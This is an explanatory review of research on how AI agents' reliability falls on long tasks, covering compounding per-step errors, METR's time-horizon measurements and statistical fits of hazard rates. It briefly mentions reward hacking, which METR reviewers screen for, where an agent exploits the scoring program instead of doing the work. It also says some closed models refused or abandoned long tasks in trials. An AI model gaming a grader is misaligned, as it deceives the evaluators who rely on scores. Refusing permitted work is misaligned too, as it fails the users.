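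Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistance), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled self-conditioning. They admit that whether a step in these runs is correct is often a matter of opinion, and an agent that repeats a failed action may have no better idea.

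It is also unclear whether deleting past mistakes from the history helps agents that act in an environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original experiment had no environment, only a record of answers. When an agent makes a mistake, it may leave behind a damaged file or a wrong booking. Deleting the mistake from the agent's history doesn't fix the file or booking, and it removes the agent's evidence that something needs fixing.

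### The same step in a longer task

Zhao's experiments address a more basic problem: a step may become harder simply because it belongs to a longer task. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and computes

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for each step k. Zhao chose the coefficients so that every result is a single digit. A 24-step task consists of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same numbers and the same correct answers. There were 100 such pairs, and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted each version eight times.

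The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48, even though those 24 steps were identical. It did worse on the longer version in 65 of the 100 pairs and better in 17. In two more experiments with new problems, the success rate fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. With the developers' recommended settings, the extra failures were concentrated near the end of the shared steps. Among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in the next six steps if the task stopped at 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued.

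The longer task has a longer input and a longer requested output. To separate their effects, Zhao also gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. This required adding a sentence to the instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each change contributed to the fall in accuracy.

| | Qwen3-8B, first 24 steps | gpt-oss-20b, first 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
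| Longer lists in the input | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More results requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total fall | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Tasks of 24 steps were too easy for the second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. In 69 of its 800 longer runs, the model gave no readable answer, which counted as failure. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the fall would have been at least 22.8 points. Longer lists made the largest difference for both models, but the number of results requested clearly mattered only for gpt-oss-20b. The estimate for the number requested also includes any effect of dropping the added sentence, so the split between the two effects is approximate.

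For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than researchers usually use to look for long-context problems. Errors were also much more likely in the second half of the long task than in the first. The share of runs that got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if errors had been equally likely in both halves. But when Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, error rates fell to the level of a short task, so the later steps were not intrinsically harder.

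These results contradict the prefix assumption, at least on this task. They also complicate the idea of a slip, because Qwen3-8B can do steps 19 to 24, and usually does, but its chance of failing on them depends on how much else it has to do. Per-step accuracy measured on short tasks therefore can't simply be multiplied out to predict accuracy on long ones.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, propose that models become less accurate when given several problems at once because they reason less about each one. They selected problems that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each problem alone, put several unrelated ones into a single prompt, and measured accuracy on each. Accuracy fell by more than the models' error rates on single problems would predict. Across models and datasets, the number of reasoning tokens per problem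 typically fell in proportion to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of problems in the prompt. At that rate, each of ten problems gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models still solve problems that need little reasoning but tend to fail those that need a lot.

Each model also had trouble with largely the same problems at different values of k, with a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for noise. The correlation between different models was only 0.24. A model's trouble with prompts containing many problems therefore looks more like a lack of ability under those conditions than bad luck, even though it can solve every problem separately.

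This mechanism can't explain all of Zhao's results. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate sums, Qwen3-8B wrote less per step as the number of steps doubled, as Li and colleagues would expect. But on the chain it wrote more, 195 tokens per step instead of 144, and accuracy still fell.

Serval found that errors can also become more frequent because later steps are harder. In the 400-step ledger, Qwen3-8B also had to add two numbers from each record and flag any record whose code had already appeared. Its rate of first errors in flagging rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to about 1.1% in the second. Errors in processing the current record remained roughly steady, and the record counter never failed in 8,000 steps. Flagging was harder in the second half because some steps required the model to recognise a code from 150 or 300 records earlier, and there were more old codes to confuse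 with new ones. At the short distances that occurred in both halves, the model missed no more repeats in the second half than in the first.

The counter was fragile in a different way. It failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, while the added text had little or no effect on the sums. An agent that appears steady in a clean test may therefore fail at the same step when its tools return a lot of text it doesn't need.

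Falling accuracy within a run is hard to interpret without this kind of detail. In Mittal's longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard rate. But the average includes steps after a mistake, and Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from one, so accuracy would fall as more runs went wrong even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant.

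Mittal also found that accuracy fell faster with length when the agent saw only a shortened history, and concluded that the number of steps matters, not the amount of text. Zhao's results with longer lists and Serval's with irrelevant blocks are evidence against such a general conclusion. Shortening the history probably helps when it removes distractions, as in Sinha and colleagues' running total, and hurts when it removes something the agent needs.

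### Many steps in a single answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, the limit was six words or fewer, even for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column of the table gives the per-step error rate that would produce each result if per-step accuracy were constant.

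| Model (all from 2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Because of cost, the researchers ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times. That is too few runs to rank Claude Sonnet 4 above Grok 4, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be due to chance. The four models were released within about five months of each other and had broadly similar scores on many short tests of the time, yet their equivalent error rates differed by a factor of 18. This suggests that those tests did not properly measure whatever made GPT-5 so much steadier.

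A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once instead of in sequence, which would make the test less informative. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which probably can't be multiplied all at once. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but with it they again managed many more.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 model variants how many times a letter was repeated in a list. Each model counted perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly, often answering with a round number such as 500 or 1,000. Newer models often had higher limits, but reasoning versions used several times as many tokens as their ordinary counterparts for little or no gain. In a Gemma 3 model, they found an internal signal that tracked the count closely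 until the length at which the answers also failed. Beyond that length, the model often no longer gave the correct number the highest probability, so drawing more samples would not reliably recover it. A steady rate of small errors would not produce this pattern, in which the model can do the task at one length but not at a somewhat greater one, although the rule is the same.

### From synthetic tasks to frontier agents

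Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models on artificial tasks. Serval's main results come from one 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, and Zhao's come from two small models. Researchers use open models partly because it is easier to rewrite their history or inspect their reasoning. Willette and colleagues excluded closed models because in trials they often refused the long task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Since reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, results obtained without reasoning may not apply well to today's agents, which normally reason before they act.

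Some of the effects also appear in stronger models. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when Li and colleagues combined ten graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly every time when asked individually. Most of the small models lost more. *LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, chains together steps that frontier models can each do separately. When *LongCoT* was released, the best model, GPT 5.2, solved 9.8% of the problems. Solving them also requires planning a path through interdependent steps, so the low score combines failures of planning and execution.

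Among the newest models tested, the software around a model affects how much its score falls on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a three-dimensional scene over several stages. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the same model worked through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The benchmark doesn't establish that a model can do every stage separately, so some of the decline may reflect harder scenes.

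*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that models can succeed at realistic work more often than p^n predicts. It tested 19 frontier and open-weight models on jobs that involve calling a series of web services. The models passed 93% of subtasks attempted individually and 74% of chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed. Across all chains of 20, the pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtask pass rates. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later work depends on. Successful runs also often made fewer than 20 calls, so a chain of 20 subtasks did not require 20 separate successes. In 77% of failed runs, again excluding chains that no model passed, the agent did the work correctly but then reported the result wrongly.

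Realistic runs also contain the failures that the controlled experiments deliberately exclude. In 1,122 failed agent runs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* traced 46% of first mistakes to reasoning and planning and 24% to actions. Among all 6,967 mistakes, 35% were in reasoning and planning and 45% were in actions, so many faulty actions were consequences of an earlier bad decision. Sinha and colleagues showed that a model can fail at execution even with a perfect plan, but in these runs the first mistake was more often in reasoning or planning than in an action.

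## How time horizons are measured

Most experiments that score every step use artificial tasks and only a few models. METR's time horizons cover models released since 2019 and use tasks more like paid software work, but METR scores only whether the agent finished each task.

### Timing people and running agents

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so slow outliers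 count for less than in an ordinary average. For tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate or on the time someone took when checking the task for faults. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks lack a valid set of human times.

METR times people who have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a newly hired or freelance expert two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

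To test an agent, METR first picks a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours.

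### The fitted curve

For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success S on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) are (t/h)^b, so doubling a task's length multiplies those odds by 2^b. On tasks twice as long as its horizon, an agent succeeds 33% of the time if b is 1 and 40% of the time if b is 0.6.

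Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve, because it is an ordinary logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. Barry's March 2026 research note for METR sets out the calculation. The program chooses the h and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar ones, and each task in a large family gets less weight. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

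t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), where h is the 50% horizon. It is a quarter of h when b = 1 and a tenth of h when b = 0.6.

The logistic curve describes how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, calls the logistic form convenient and does not claim that it shows how a model's reasoning breaks down. Fitting an exponential curve instead gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always passes and tasks that it always fails. At lengths near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks and always failed another third.

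### Why human time is not a number of steps

METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

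This definition excludes the cases where the compounding formula applies most simply. An agent that gets each maths problem right 99% of the time would almost never get all 1,000 right, but the work would still count as one hour long on METR's scale. The running totals that Sinha and colleagues used could also be split among many people, since numbers can be added in any order. GPT-5's 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy therefore cannot be converted into hours on METR's scale.

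Of two tasks that each take an expert three hours, one may consist of a hundred routine actions while the other depends on one difficult idea. Agents also tend to take fewer actions than people, because they often write a program in one go when a person would build it up by trial and error. Converting a time horizon into a number of steps would therefore require counting the agent's steps separately.

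### The trend up to early 2026

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

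| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of starting date matters a great deal. A doubling time of 196 days means that horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold. (The two figures for the whole period agree partly because both use the original results for models from before 2023.)

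The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. On the new suite, the 50% horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

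METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so few tasks are hard enough to show where such a model's success rate begins to fall. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the 95% interval ran from just under three hours to just over twelve.

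Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these capabilities have become harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.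 That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it looks more like a continuation of the recent trend than a change in it.

Most of the human completion times in the new suite are expert estimates rather than measurements, so the time horizons of the strongest models depend more than before on how accurate those estimates are.

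METR also added tasks that require judgment and that no program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to establish a trend.

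The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did less well on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original suite. Faisal describes a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. It put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes for Google DeepMind and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. METR's measurements could still be right despite this gap, because employees' requests often rely on background that an outsider lacks and have no automatic test of success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

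### How much the analysis changes the result

The method can be sensitive to a few surprising failures. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task and the agent fails, that failure adds ten times as large a penalty to the fit as a failure on a task where the chance was 50%. The fit can reduce this penalty by making the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raises the 50% horizon.

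Barry measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the chart, by changing all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Across recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its method, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

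The task lengths are noisy as well. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are likely to be the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, so the strongest models' horizons are probably too high. Barry estimated the size of this bias by adding more noise, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but it is so uncertain that Barry cautions against relying on it.

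Barry considers the selection of tasks a bigger problem than any of these. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Nearly all of that change comes from just five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A few tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially near the top of the range. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the RE-Bench tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate.

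Errors in the human task times affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28 to 47%.

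An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would seem shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and re-analysed results for 26 models on all 228 tasks. In their first model, the logarithm of the odds of success is

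α − β × f(log t)

where α is the agent's ability, β is a slope common to all agents, and f is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, provided that it never falls. Their second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and allows for an agent's repeated runs on a task tending to end the same way.

The estimated function f, which relates task length to difficulty, is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the agents in the data, a typical 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a typical 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

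To check their models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Both models had better average scores than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those agents' new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. In the flat region, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon, so the exact point where an agent's success rate crosses 50% is hard to determine.

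The exponential trend still holds, but what it measures is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, α, plotted on a suitable scale, nearly match METR's published horizons, and do so more closely than their own corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks the length of task an agent can do. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that a straight-line relationship is not guaranteed for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which is the case for the week-long tasks in the November update. Outside software, other researchers have found that the time humans take on a task is a poor predictor of AI success in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful work.

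### Is the 80% horizon keeping up?

METR's 2025 paper found that 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. METR has continued to describe the two trends as "very similar". If agents were getting better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on shorter ones, their 50% horizons should grow faster than their 80% horizons. Equal growth keeps the ratio between the two horizons constant, so b is the same for old and new agents.

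Figures for individual models suggest the gap may have widened since. Those for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which copied them from METR's report on GPT-5. Those for Opus 4.6 come from Barry's note.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 70 min | 10 | 0.60 |

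From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. The curves for both models predict a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task.

This is weak evidence of a real change. The first two rows use the original suite and the third uses Time Horizon 1.1, and the change of suite alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. METR's fitting mistake can't explain the difference, because it made the earlier curves too shallow, so correcting it should make the earlier ratios smaller. Opus 4.6's shallow slope also depends heavily on its failures on very short tasks. Those may be genuine slips, but the formula makes them affect its predicted success on tasks of every length. When Barry excluded them, the ratio was only about four.

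The slope may not be worth estimating separately for each model. Barry compared ways of fitting the data and found that a curve with a single slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons is about five for every model, so both horizons must double at the same rate. The similarity of the trends is then built into the method and can't be evidence that reliability has kept pace.

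Nguyen and Fithian's results add another complication, because the 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which difficulty barely rises with human time. Suppose the difficulty gap between the tasks an agent passes 80% of the time and those it passes half the time stays constant. If this range lies between the two horizons, they will be far apart in human time. Once the 80% horizon has moved beyond 30 minutes, the same gap will correspond to a smaller ratio between the horizons, even though the agent has become no more consistent.

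## What success curves reveal about failure within a task

METR's curves show the share of tasks of each length that an agent completes, but not when failed attempts went wrong. Several researchers have still tried to infer from the curves' shape whether an agent's hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant as it works, because a constant rate should produce a recognisable curve.

### Ord's half-life

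In May 2025, Ord proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Getting through s minutes of work and then t more is then as likely as completing two separate tasks of those lengths, so the success curve must satisfy S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t). Only exponential curves do. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time,

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

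The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and it makes no difference whether one treats an hour's work as six ten-minute pieces or as sixty one-minute pieces. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve:

t_p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 0.8 the answer is 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. (If three stretches of work each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed 51% of the time.) METR's 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise. But both figures come from METR's logistic curve, so the ratio partly reflects METR's choice of curve.

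Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not compare the fits formally, but called for someone to do so. If the exponential is right, he argued, long tasks probably consist of many parts that must all go right, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than an exponential curve would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the constant hazard that an exponential implies would put them at about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%.

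In the web version of the essay, Ord also draws on METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate. If every horizon grows by the same factor, the success curve stretches along the time axis without changing shape. With a constant hazard, the agent's risk of failure then falls by that factor at every point in the task, halving every seven months on the figures of the time. Agents would therefore be improving in reliability on short tasks as fast as in their ability to do long ones.

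Ord says this holds whatever the shape of the curve, but the two factors are equal only when the hazard is constant. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, halving the hazard at every minute would triple the 50% horizon but multiply the 80% horizon by only 2.25. The two matching trends are also weaker evidence for equal growth than they seem. METR (2026) notes that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit each horizon separately.

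*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a quite different account that explains the data about as well. It treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task. In the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, a player of strength a beats one of strength d with probability a/(a + d). If a task's strength is its length t and the agent's strength is h, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1. This account treats a longer task as a stronger opponent rather than a longer sequence of steps, so the curve doesn't show when the agent fails within a task.

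### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible survival curve to METR's data in January. The idea came from Peto's paradox, a puzzle in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to suppress errors. Hamilton wondered whether larger models might similarly become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task.

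The Weibull curve adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ − 1), so it is constant when κ is 1, rises over time when κ is larger and falls when κ is smaller. With κ = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. The table shows the success rates that different values of κ give for the same 50% horizon. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models of the time.

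| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Sixteen times | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

Every model had a shape below 1. Hamilton interpreted this as good news for long tasks, since agents would not be accumulating errors. He took the lower figure for people to mean that they are better at correcting mistakes, and that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. He found no link between shape and model size, though his supporting chart compares models by accuracy, not number of parameters. The overall hazard was far lower for newer and stronger models. On this reading, scaling makes agents fail less often but doesn't make their failure rate fall any faster during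 a task.

Hamilton was cautious about these results because the fit has to estimate two correlated numbers from limited data, and the weakest models fail so early that the shapes of their curves mean little. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. In Barry's later tests for METR (2026), the Weibull curve predicted unseen results about as well as most of the logistic curves.

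Twelve days after Hamilton's post, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He noted that the shapes clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years, so nearly all the progress had come from the curve's scale. If the shape stays fixed, every horizon still grows by the same factor, as he had argued earlier, but halving the hazard at each minute multiplies them all by 3.2 when the shape, κ, is 0.6.

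Claude Opus 4.5's result puzzled Ord. The model had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, and he had expected the fit to give it a shape closer to the human one. Instead, its shape was like other models' and its scale was like people's. He suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to explain this. He also warned that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

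Failures on trivially easy tasks may account for some of the low shape estimates. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 12-hour half-life should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts. With a shape of 0.6, it should fail about once in 75. A few unexpected failures on very short tasks are therefore enough to lower the estimated shape. Hamilton thinks even the best systems have a background rate of random error like this. Suppose an agent has a small fixed chance of misreading the instructions at the start of any task. Its hazard would fall after the first minute, but that wouldn't mean it becomes steadier over the next eight hours.

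### Pooling easy and hard tasks

A falling curve of this kind can also arise when no agent's hazard falls. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on half of all tasks and 1 per hour on the other half. The pooled success rate on tasks of t hours is the average of e^(−0.1t) and e^(−t), and the table gives the hazard rate implied by this average.

| Hours | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Pooled success | Pooled hazard per hour |
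|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard starts at 0.55, the average of the two rates. After three hours it is only about 0.16, because 94% of the successes by then are on the easier tasks. A Weibull curve through the pooled success rates at one and three hours would have a shape of about 0.65, well within the range Hamilton found for leading models, even though the hazard on each task is constant. The same result holds when METR uses different tasks at each length instead of following the same ones for hours, because the average at each length is the same.

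Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. Ord raised it in a footnote in 2025 but doesn't return to it in his revision the following year. He wrote in the footnote that some tasks are probably easier than others per minute of human time, and that a constant hazard could hold for every task without being visible in the average. The text it accompanied suggested that the human curve might be an average over people of different ability. METR's human results pool people as well as tasks, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may have little to do with how well people correct their mistakes.

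METR's data leave little doubt that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. If the time a task takes humans determined an agent's chance of success and runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. Even after giving every task its own difficulty and every agent its own ability, they needed an extra allowance for this agreement, so some of it is specific to the combination of agent and task.

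Their finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard also fits poorly with a survival reading. On that reading, agents would sometimes fail in the first two minutes of a task, hardly ever fail in the next 28, and then start failing again. A more natural explanation is that METR's half-hour tasks happen to be easier for their length than its two-minute tasks.

### What a success curve can rule out

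Zhao works out exactly how much the pooled curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where k is the shape of the hazard within a task, s sets its overall level, and Z is a multiplier for the difficulty of the particular task. The multiplier can vary in any way between tasks, as long as long tasks don't tend to have larger or smaller values than short ones. Averaging over tasks with different values of Z can make the curve shallower but never steeper. METR's curve with slope b is therefore compatible with any within-task shape k that is at least b, and with no smaller one. In the same way, a pooled Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that k is 0.6 or more.

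Suppose every task has a constant hazard, λ, and that λ varies between tasks following an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average of e^(−λt) is then exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve when b = 1. Zhao ran a simulation in which every task had a constant hazard but difficulty followed a different pattern, and obtained a pooled Weibull shape of 0.53. This is lower than any of the figures for leading models that Ord found persuasive.

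Only a rising hazard could produce a slope above 1, which occurs when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Zhao's fits to the original METR suite give slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, but without intervals. The horizons that METR published for the same two models imply slopes below 1, partly because of METR's fitting mistake, so these two cases are weak evidence of a rising hazard.

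We can't tell from the success curve whether an agent ever slips, meaning that it fails a task it sometimes passes. As k grows without limit, the curve stays the same, but each task becomes one that the agent either always passes or always fails.

### Using repeated runs

Repeated runs on the same tasks can separate these cases, under some assumptions. If two runs on a task are independent, both succeed with probability p², which in Zhao's formula doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times longer doubles it too. Averaged over tasks, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t is therefore the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t:

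pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

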